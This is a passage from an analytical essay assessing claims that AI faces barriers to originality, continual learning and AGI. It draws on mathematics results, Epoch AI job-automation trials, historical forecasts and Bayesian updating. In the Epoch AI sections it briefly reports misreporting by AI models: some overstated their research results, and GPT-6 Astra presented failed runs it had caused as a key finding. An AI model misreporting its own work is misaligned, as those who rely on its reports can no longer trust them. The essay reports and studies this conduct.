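Doubts about machine originality are much older than LLMs. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, and that nobody could be certain their own original work had not simply grown from what they had been taught. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of text from its training data.

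Dwarkesh Patel put a more pointed version of the claim to Dario Amodei in an August 2023 interview. He said the models had memorised most of what people have written but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would soon connect facts from different places and find a cure for something.

The claim that LLMs only recombine what they have read rules nothing out until someone specifies which combinations don't count as original, since even a new proof combines known rules of inference. Patel's remark is much clearer, but it described the models of the time and made no prediction. The 2025 forum post on scaling turned the same observation into a barrier claim with a 2032 deadline.

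"Discovery" can refer to at least three achievements:

- Solving a posed problem means answering a question that somebody else has already stated clearly.
- Choosing a good problem means finding a question, or an experiment, whose answer will matter.
- Forming a new concept means introducing an idea that changes which questions people can ask, as curved spacetime did in physics.

### Open problems in mathematics

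Mathematics offers the cleanest test of problem-solving, because people have listed thousands of unsolved problems whose answers no model can have memorised. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August an internal version of Astra solved ten more open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000.

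On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems that specialists had failed to solve, so the model fully solved about 6% of them. This partly answers Marcus's complaint about the missing failure rate.

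Most of these results took very little human work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that they took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), by the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes the same analysis as finding that, of the top 300 problems, AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 in 2026, while people working without AI resolved seven.

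Counterexamples are clearly a minority of the AI results, which is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding them. A sceptic might suspect this because one counterexample disproves a conjecture, and a fast machine can try a great many candidates. If that explained the results, an unusually large share would be counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. With about 88 AI results, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so we can't conclude that AI relies on counterexamples less than people do. Counterexamples also account for 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%.

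These results refute the claim that LLMs cannot make discoveries, if solving a famous open problem counts as one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics.

Some of the proofs do merely recombine known ideas, in the ordinary sense. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. (The full Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.) Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Yet nobody had previously excluded zeros from more than a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie.

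The mathematician Roman Sauer describes a similar experience with his own work in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of his favourite tricks is to replace a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. OpenAI's model used this trick and two papers that relied on it to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative". If these solutions count as recombination, then being able only to recombine existing ideas is not much of a limit.

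### Choosing problems and forming concepts

Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures should be. People posed all the problems in these counts, so anyone who now says that machines cannot pose good problems has changed the claim to a more demanding one. But some sceptics had already said in early 2025 that solving problems would not lead to new paradigms, so not everyone who holds the new version invented it afterwards as an excuse.

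The best evidence about choosing concerns the choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill could not decide the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task, which means it would need about 43% as much computing power for the same result.

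This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that models were then only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. A claim in late 2025 that models lacked the taste to choose good experiments would have been true but out of date within a year. However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight research tasks, and choosing what to study is a bigger decision than choosing the next experiment.

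Models have done much worse at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to improve the training of neural networks and compared their results with a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

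This test has a clear measure and a natural passing score of 100%, but it sets a high standard for the models. A method becomes well known because it worked, so Epoch AI was comparing each model with a human success rather than a typical week of human research. Researchers who had not seen the method would need to attempt the same task before we could say that the models are worse than people at inventing methods.

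Two newer models, unlike the first two, already knew the human method. They did better but did not fully solve the task either, which suggests that part of the difficulty is making a method work, not only thinking of it.

The AI company Prime Intellect also let agents run AI research by themselves, this time without internet access in case existing proposals had been distracting them. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled ones in the literature. Most human improvements to AI training also resemble something in the literature, so a claim that machines cannot do original research needs to include how often people produce fundamentally new methods.

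There is far less evidence about new concepts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understood the "clever new ideas" in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do many new things. We could check this by tracking which ideas mathematicians adopt. A sceptic might claim that before the end of 2029, no definition first introduced in an AI-written proof will appear in 50 papers by mathematicians who don't work for an AI company. Three mathematicians accepted by both sides would decide whether a definition was new. Adoption takes years, so finding no such definition before the deadline would mean little.

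### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that an AI system could pass only by producing a new concept. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

The task is an excellent choice in some ways. We know the problem has an answer that somebody could find from that starting point. We can also check the answer numerically. The theory accounts for an extra rotation of Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds per century, and predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds. The prediction Einstein published in 1911 was only about half the latter figure, so a system that repeated the literature of the time would get the wrong number.

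But the proposal, as reported, leaves most of the eight parts open, including the number of attempts, the budget, the deadline and the judge. It is also unclear whether a system would pass if it found the right principles but not the final equations.

The prompt could change what the test measures. If someone asks the system for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity, they have already chosen the problem for it. Any further hint, such as a suggestion to use curved geometry, gives away much of the new concept too. Because the prompt writers will all know the answer, they will find it hard to avoid such hints.

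The training cutoff date matters for the same reason. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry he would need. A system trained only on work published up to 1904, before special relativity, would face a much harder test of concept formation.

Later editions and wrongly dated documents in the training data could leak the answer, so the testers should check that the system cannot answer questions about events after 1911. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train a leading model, so a failure might reflect the poor sample efficiency of LLMs rather than a lack of originality.

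A complete version of the barrier claim might be that, before the end of 2030, no system trained only on material from before 1912 will produce equations equivalent to Einstein's and the correct figures for the precession of Mercury's orbit and the Sun's bending of starlight. The system would get 100 attempts, $10 million for training and running costs, and a prompt that asks only for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity. Three physicists would judge whether its equations are equivalent to Einstein's.

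Passing this test would be very strong evidence that a machine can form an important new concept, but failing it would be much weaker evidence that the machine can't, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed as well. The test suits Hassabis's definition of AGI, but not one based on the median human. A failure would be more informative if the test used ten discoveries from different decades instead of one of the hardest ever made.

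### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after training has ended. In June 2025 Patel argued, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that the lack of it was the main reason companies were not getting more use out of LLMs. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast. His argument goes roughly like this:

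1. People are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of their raw intelligence.
2. LLMs do not do this. Their weights stay fixed between training runs, and a model loses what it picked up in a session when the session ends.
3. The available substitutes, such as better prompts, written summaries and extra training for each task, don't come close to what a human employee does.
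4. So LLMs cannot replace most office workers, however capable they are on the first day.
5. Adding continual learning will probably take years.

The first premise is plausible for most jobs, though its importance varies. A new translator is useful immediately, whereas a new manager may need months to learn how a company works. The second premise was a fair description of 2025's products, if we ignore the notes some of them kept. Patel acknowledged that models improve within a session. When he rewrote an LLM's bad paragraphs and showed it the result, its later suggestions got better.

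Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Patel compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing notes for the next student. No student learns to play by reading the notes, however good they become.

The usual objection is that memory files and long contexts may be enough. A memory file is a set of notes that an agent writes for itself and rereads in later sessions. An employee who wrote down 1,000 words of useful lessons every working day would have 125,000 words, or roughly 170,000 tokens, after six months (about 125 working days). Several leading models can take in a million tokens at once, so these notes would fit easily. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argued that learning within a long context, together with broad training, might make continual learning unnecessary.

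Patel had anticipated part of this. He expected summaries to work better in programming than elsewhere, because so much of a programmer's work is already text. Even there, he found that a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement after its session was summarised, because the summary left out the reason for the change. So the limit may be what people and models can put into words, more than how much text a model can take in.

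Results since then support the objection over short periods. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by using saved reasoning and summaries, without changing its weights. But a game lasts for hours, and Patel was writing about an editor who understands a programme's audience after six months.

Patel gave dates as well as reasons. He estimated a 50% chance that AI will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and a 50% chance that it will learn on the job as easily as a person, for any white-collar work, by 2032. These forecasts are specific, but no single outcome can refute a 50% forecast, so his premises will be easier to test.

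### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has repeatedly tried to get AI to do its staff's jobs. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tested models on a set of his own regular tasks in *how close is ai to taking my job*. The models failed all of them, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

The organisation expanded the experiment that autumn. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

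Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. They explain that the models still failed, since an editor would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may have satisfied the easier items.

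In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This doesn't necessarily conflict with *TasteVal*, where Opus 5.5 beat the experts, because a separate coding agent ran the experiments there, while Astra had to set up its own and notice that something had gone wrong.

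Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

This is good evidence that models could not yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but it's weaker evidence for Patel's explanation. Each model had one attempt per task, so none could learn from an editor's comments. A newly hired person might also have failed on the first day.

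The design task bears more directly on his third premise. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics in front of it and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean one. But the designer already worked at Epoch AI, so they had practice as well as examples. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models struggled to pick up patterns from examples, which we would not expect if long contexts could fully replace experience.

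The choice of tasks also affects the conclusion. Before the October test, the researchers dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models can do, scores will stay low for the same reason they are low on each new ARC test, and the number of tasks removed each year would be a better measure of progress.

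To test learning itself, Epoch AI could give a model and several new employees the same 30 assignments in order, with an editor's comments after each one. The model could keep notes, reread all its earlier work or update its weights. Patel's claim would be that before the end of 2028, no model will meet as many of the editor's requirements on the last five assignments as the average new employee does. Epoch AI should also record how much each of them improved, since a model could match the employees just by starting out better. In that case, the fourth step of Patel's argument would fail for that job even if the second were still true.

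### The bear case

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis questioned both the originality and the lasting competence of LLMs. He argued that they can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, as well as very similar problems, and that people overestimate how far they generalise because they don't know what the data contains. He also thought that users unknowingly do much of the thinking when they pick out a model's good ideas and ignore the bad ones. He therefore expected LLMs to become useful tools but not to lead to AGI, and he wrote down a number of predictions.

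| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, will probably be beaten | End of 2025 | Too early: models reached 94% by September 2026 |
| Models up to GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements, "nothing paradigm-shifting" | GPT-6's release | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| Reports of AI innovating autonomously will prove misleading or cherry-picked | No date | Wrong in mathematics |
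| Reinforcement learning will not meaningfully generalise beyond work that is easy to check | No date | Open |
| LLMs will be useful tools, without AGI or broad agents from the current approach | 2030s | Not yet due |

The 94% comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The sceptic had expected progress on FrontierMath sooner than it came, but he added that the benchmark might not be solved for years, so his forecast allowed for both fast and slow progress.

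His prediction about innovations failed more clearly. He had objected that in one earlier success, scientists gave the AI a problem they already knew was easy and then picked the right hypothesis from its suggestions. Neither objection applies well to OpenAI's October results. Specialists had worked on many of these problems for years, so nobody knew they were easy, and 42% of the results come with a complete, computer-checked proof.

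Ruthenis wrote that LLMs were as bad at sustained, purposeful work as they had been in the days of GPT-3.5. He also expected rival views of AI progress to lose their credibility by the end of 2025, but METR's time horizons kept growing.

To his credit, he named an exception in advance. He wrote that if mathematics were "solved", he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He expected that this would not happen. He gave no threshold for "solved", so it is hard to say whether it has happened. A model that fully solves 6% of 4,000 open problems has not solved mathematics, but settling a third of the most-discussed ones in a year is surely close to what he was worried about.

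When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he linked to a list of observations. Another commenter complained that the list amounted to waiting until LLMs were already AGI. Yudkowsky's question concerns the same problem. A forecaster who names only very impressive achievements as evidence against his view will, if he is wrong, find out very late.

The prediction about reinforcement learning has held up best. Epoch AI's models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement, as he would have expected. The word "meaningfully" could make the prediction compatible with almost any result, but we can remove it by comparing the two kinds of task. Epoch AI could publish separate scores each year for tasks that a computer can check and tasks that people have to judge. The prediction would fail if models reached the employee standard on the second kind within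 a year of reaching it on the first.

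## Which barrier claims helped forecasters

Ruthenis wrote that "solved" mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Few people who claim a barrier say how much they would change their forecast if machines overcame it. A claim is informative if a forecaster should expect clearly different futures depending on whether machines pass its test.

### How far a result should move a forecast

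To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some obstacle to AGI is real, and someone proposes a test with a deadline. If the obstacle is real, a machine has only a 10% chance of passing in time, perhaps through a shortcut. If it isn't, the chance is 70%.

If the obstacle has a 50% chance of being real, and the chance of a pass is 10% if it is real and 70% if it isn't, then the total chance of a pass is 40% (5% + 35%). A pass lowers the chance that the obstacle is real to 12.5% (5/40), and a failure raises it to 75% (45/60).

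The forecaster also has to decide how much the obstacle matters. Suppose AGI by a certain date is 20% likely with the obstacle and 60% likely without it. Before the test, the forecast is 40%. Afterwards it is

- after a pass: 12.5% × 20% + 87.5% × 60% = 55%
- after a failure: 75% × 20% + 25% × 60% = 30%.

Now suppose that a machine would pass 60% of the time even if the obstacle were real, because developers can train on thousands of similar questions. A pass then lowers the chance that the obstacle is real from 50% to only 46%, and the AGI forecast barely changes.

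| Chance of a pass if the obstacle is real | Chance of a pass if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a pass | AGI forecast after a pass | AGI forecast after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7 to 1 | 55% | 30% |
| 60% | 70% | 1.2 to 1 | 41.5% | 37% |

A good test barely helps forecasters if the obstacle has little to do with AGI. If AGI were 42% likely without the obstacle and 38% likely with it, a pass on the better test would also raise the forecast to only 41.5%. For example, Deep Blue settled whether a chess program could beat everyone, but that had little bearing on when AGI would arrive.

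This forecaster should never go above 60%, however many tests machines pass, because other things could still prevent AGI by that date. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, also have to average to the original one (40% × 55% + 60% × 30% = 40%). A sceptic who plans to become more sceptical after a failure but stay just as sceptical after a pass is therefore making a mistake.

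### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, called for ten people to spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The four organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers. The group had divided the problem sensibly into parts and knew about many of the difficulties.

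Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge the prediction very wrong. They suggest that the organisers were used to simplifying hard problems successfully and had no reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder for a machine than advanced calculation. The verdict may be slightly harsh, since the organisers didn't define how much progress would count as "a significant advance", and Herbert Simon and Allen Newell brought a program to Dartmouth that could prove theorems in logic. But the tasks took far longer than anyone at the conference expected.

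Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, did better. In 1965 he described a cycle in which early successes led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he expected the cycle to continue. He thought the programs of the time would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, found that these criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

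Dreyfus was wrong about the remedy. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that in the long run people would have to think about machines that were not digital. Neural networks running on digital chips now handle ambiguity and context very well. Muehlhauser partly defends him, arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Forecasters in 1965 would have needed to know which he meant, because a limit on symbolic methods implied a long delay until somebody found a different method, whereas a limit on all digital computers would have ruled out neural networks running on them too.

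Hinton later made a similar mistake. Marcus reports in *Deep Learning* (2018) that Hinton had become "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation because it depended on labelled data. This dependence was a real weakness, but backpropagation was not the cause, since LLMs use it to learn from unlabelled text.

Shannon's doubts were more useful than Dreyfus's. In 1961 he said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple, easily described function. This description fits neural networks fairly well, although engineers simulated them on ordinary computers. A forecaster who took Shannon seriously would have expected slow progress and known to watch for systems of that kind.

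Dreyfus picked out particular difficulties, and most of them did hold the field back for decades. That is the best reply to critics who have compared him to a stopped clock, meaning that anyone who says "no" to every AI milestone will usually be right while progress is slow. He did less well on chess. Armstrong and colleagues credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, but one beat him in 1967.

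The optimists of the time made claims that were harder to test. In the same 1961 discussion, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The mathematician I. J. Good did give dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years.

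Muehlhauser guesses that if he had looked into the question at the time, he might have believed the hype after less than 15 hours of reading and conversations with optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40 hours. He says he can't be sure, because he already knew the outcome.

### Forty limitations of deep learning

In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute interviewed 25 experts, including machine learning researchers, philosophers and neuroscientists. She asked them what limited deep learning as a route to human-level performance on economically useful thinking, and collected 40 limitations. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, by Cremer and Whittlestone, lists 34 missing abilities drawn from the interviews, each with a one-line definition.

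None of the 34 has a measure, a passing score or a date. They fall into three groups, though some could arguably go in another:

- Thirty describe something a system does, such as answering questions about an image or learning from small amounts of data, so somebody could write a test for them.
- Three concern the inside of the network. These are forming abstract representations, attaching symbols to them, and being interpretable to people.
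- One, "conscious perception", has no agreed test.

To see how the list has fared without picking convenient examples, we can take every fourth ability, starting with the first.

| Ability | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Achieved in games | GPT-6 Astra found out by experiment what objects do in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Breaking tasks and objects into parts | Achieved in software | Agents complete many projects that take people days |
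| Recombining familiar parts | Mostly achieved | SCAN and Alexander's image bet, though Marcus still finds failures |
| Grammar | Achieved | Chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes in English |
| Estimating uncertainty | Open | Models have overstated the results of their own research |
| Flexible memory | Partly achieved | Notes and summaries work for hours, but perhaps not for months on the job |
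| Exploring by oneself | Achieved in games | ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions |
| Judging by newly given rules | Mostly achieved | Models can apply a scoring scheme they first meet in the prompt |
| Conscious perception | Cannot be tested | None |

Six of the nine have been achieved or mostly achieved in at least one demanding setting. The experts didn't specify a setting, so nobody can say whether they were wrong. Someone who had causal reasoning in medicine in mind, for example, could fairly object that a video game is too easy a test. The claim about grammar was doubtful even when the experts made it, since GPT-2 had already come fairly close to human performance on BLiMP in 2019.

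In 2023 an online commenter wrote that most of the barriers on Cremer's list had "already been smashed through", giving grammar as an example. The claim now looks broadly right for abilities that people can test, but it was premature at the time. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, had a 50% time horizon of a few minutes, and no AI system could yet explore an unfamiliar game as well as a person.

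Gwern Branwen complained in 2021 that the interviews took place before GPT-3 and that some of the experts' remarks were already obsolete. Cremer replied that a year's progress would not clearly settle the argument, because both optimists and pessimists relied partly on worldviews that nobody could yet falsify. She was probably right about the experts, but this also means that overcoming a barrier on the list couldn't give forecasters much evidence. If people would keep their worldview whether AI passed or failed, the likelihood ratio they assign to a pass must be close to one. Cremer sensibly suggested that pessimists set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

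Cremer and Whittlestone also turned such a list into a map, with an arrow from each ability to those it would help make possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a "canary", an early warning that others may soon follow. On their first map, which they offered only as an illustration, the canaries were flexible memory and symbol-like representations.

This is a good idea because progress on a canary should change a forecast more than progress on an isolated skill. But the first map would not have given much warning. It had an arrow from flexible memory to reasoning by analogy, but LLMs became good at analogies even though their weights were fixed and they forgot each conversation when it ended. This does not refute the map, because the arrows were meant as influences, not strict requirements. Symbol-like representations are also a poor warning sign, since researchers still disagree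 about whether LLMs have them. Cremer and Whittlestone add in *Artificial Canaries* (2021) that a canary might unlock other abilities so quickly that it leaves little time to prepare.

### Predictions with dates

A prediction with a date is testable but may still contain very little information. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Among experts and non-experts alike, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern, so there was little reason to trust the others.

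Dates are more useful when they come with particular tasks. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and he has scored them publicly every January since. Many say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, which makes them barrier claims with a deadline:

- A driverless taxi service in a major American city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even in a limited area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, which was about eight years too soon for Brooks, unless the occasional help from remote staff disqualifies it.
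- Dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030.
- A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048.

Brooks's forecast about taxis was useful even though it failed. It made clear what he expected and, eight years before his date, gave people a reason to think he had overestimated the difficulty of city driving. People would find it much harder to agree on whether a robot "seems" as faithful as a dog.

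The annual State of AI Report scores its predictions for the year ahead in a similar way. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate would be impressive if most of the forecasts were long shots, but poor if most were near-certainties.

Forecasters can solve this problem by giving probabilities. For each of five areas, Cotra named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. In mathematics, the 80% task was the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the 20% task was a paper in a top journal. This comes close to answering Yudkowsky's question, because each pair shows roughly where she expects the limit of AI's abilities to be.

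We can then measure whether believing in a barrier improved someone's forecasts. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose extending the recent trend gives a machine a 60% chance of passing a test, while someone who believes in a barrier says 20%.

| Result | Penalty for following the trend | Penalty for believing in the barrier |
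|---|---|---|
| Machine fails by the deadline | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Machine passes by the deadline | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The believer does better over many such tests if machines pass fewer than 40% of them. This scoring is fair to people whose barriers eventually fell but lasted as long as they had said. Bar-Hillel's pessimism about translation would have scored very well on every ten-year forecast between 1960 and about 2000, even though he was wrong about what no "imaginable" program could do.

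### Doubters, experts and trends

Experts' doubts have often been misplaced. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2019. Their median forecast for when a machine could write a good school history essay slipped from early 2025 to late 2026, yet GPT-4 was writing good ones in 2023. In both surveys, the researchers expected that machines would not learn from a single example until about 2030 or 2031, so they did see sample efficiency as one of the harder problems.

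In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question had no date and did not say how much an approach could change before it stopped being "current", though people often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far away. If AGI came from an LLM with a new kind of memory, both the 76% and many of the other respondents could claim to have been right.

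A forecaster can also agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon. Chollet does not think pretraining alone will lead to AGI, yet he has repeatedly moved his forecast earlier because people found other methods. The survey therefore shows that most of these researchers thought something was missing, but not how long it would take to find.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, made the largest errors. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was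 more bullish than most, had expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026.

Another group did rather well over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the actual results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
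| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but o3 had already raised the record from 2% to 24%, so the respondents could extrapolate from a recent jump. The other two errors were both in the direction Todd found.

The best-known optimistic scenario of 2025, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the scenario's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published graph, which contained an error. Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule about original wording, the 0.66 is the better measure, because readers saw the published graph. The project deserves credit for publishing both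 numbers.

Anyone who expected a barrier to slow AI sharply in 2025 and 2026 would therefore have done worse than someone who extended the trends. That doesn't refute each barrier claim individually, because forecasters rarely say which obstacle led them to forecast slow progress. A superforecaster may have been thinking about data, electricity, regulation or no specific barrier.

### Six kinds of claim compared

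Barrier claims differ in how easy they are to test, whether their estimate of the delay was accurate, and whether anyone changed a forecast when they were disproved.

| Kind of claim | Could people test it? | Did it predict a delay correctly? | Did its fall change forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Only after somebody extracted a prediction | Dreyfus did for symbolic methods; Searle predicted none | Rarely |
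| Single example | Yes, within minutes | Bar-Hillel's box in the pen did; LeCun's pushed table did not | Rarely, since new examples are easy to find |
| Benchmark | Yes | ARC-AGI-1 did for about five years | Sometimes, as with Chollet |
| Resource curve | Yes, once someone fixes the task and score | Probably in robotics; not in Atari games | Little evidence |
| Mechanism | Yes, one assumption at a time | Perceptrons did for single-layer networks; compounding errors did not for LLMs | It changed what researchers worked on |
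| Dated list | Yes, if the tasks are clear | Mixed, as with Brooks | Too early to say for most |

Philosophical arguments have the weakest record as forecasts, but the best of them identified a problem with particular approaches to AI. Dreyfus's remarks about context would have helped someone decide which research programmes to doubt, whereas Searle's argument was compatible with any machine capability and so gave no such guidance.

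Single examples are the easiest tests to run and usually the least informative. A chatbot's correct answer to LeCun's pushed-table example should have changed an AGI forecast only slightly, because a system can know about tables and still lack many other things. Caplan's midterm was a partial exception, because he had said beforehand what grade he expected and when.

Benchmarks have probably changed the most minds. They cover many examples, and their scores show progress before any system passes. But a high score often meant less than the designers had expected, as with Winograd schemas. Chollet's puzzles were a better test. Ordinary LLMs failed them for years, until a different kind of training helped models do well on them, which gave Chollet good reason to bring his forecast forward.

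A resource curve is informative even in years when no machine passes, because a forecaster can extend its trend. People have made surprisingly few AGI forecasts this way, perhaps because the curves for Atari, grammar and robotics differ so much.

Mechanisms are the most useful to researchers because they show which part needs to change. They are less useful for predicting dates if the change requires a new idea. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that people can reach through hard work from those that need an unexpected insight, and they used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind, whose date nobody could sensibly predict. Alpöge and Claude's proof suggests that AI may make insights arrive faster. A claim that something needs "one more breakthrough" therefore implies a shorter delay now than it did in 2014, though nobody knows how much shorter.

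Dated lists of tasks make an author's expectations clearest, but the tasks are difficult to choose, as Marcus's two lists showed. A list with a wide range of difficulty is better than one with only major achievements, because the easier tasks will show early whether the author expects too much or too little.

It is hard to say what moves forecasters in general. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the date was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and broke several supposed barriers at once. But the surveys had no question about which of these barriers respondents had believed in, so the 13-year change can't be credited to any one of them. Hofstadter did name a cause, telling an interviewer in 2023 that language models had upended his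 beliefs about AI.

### Which claims people remember

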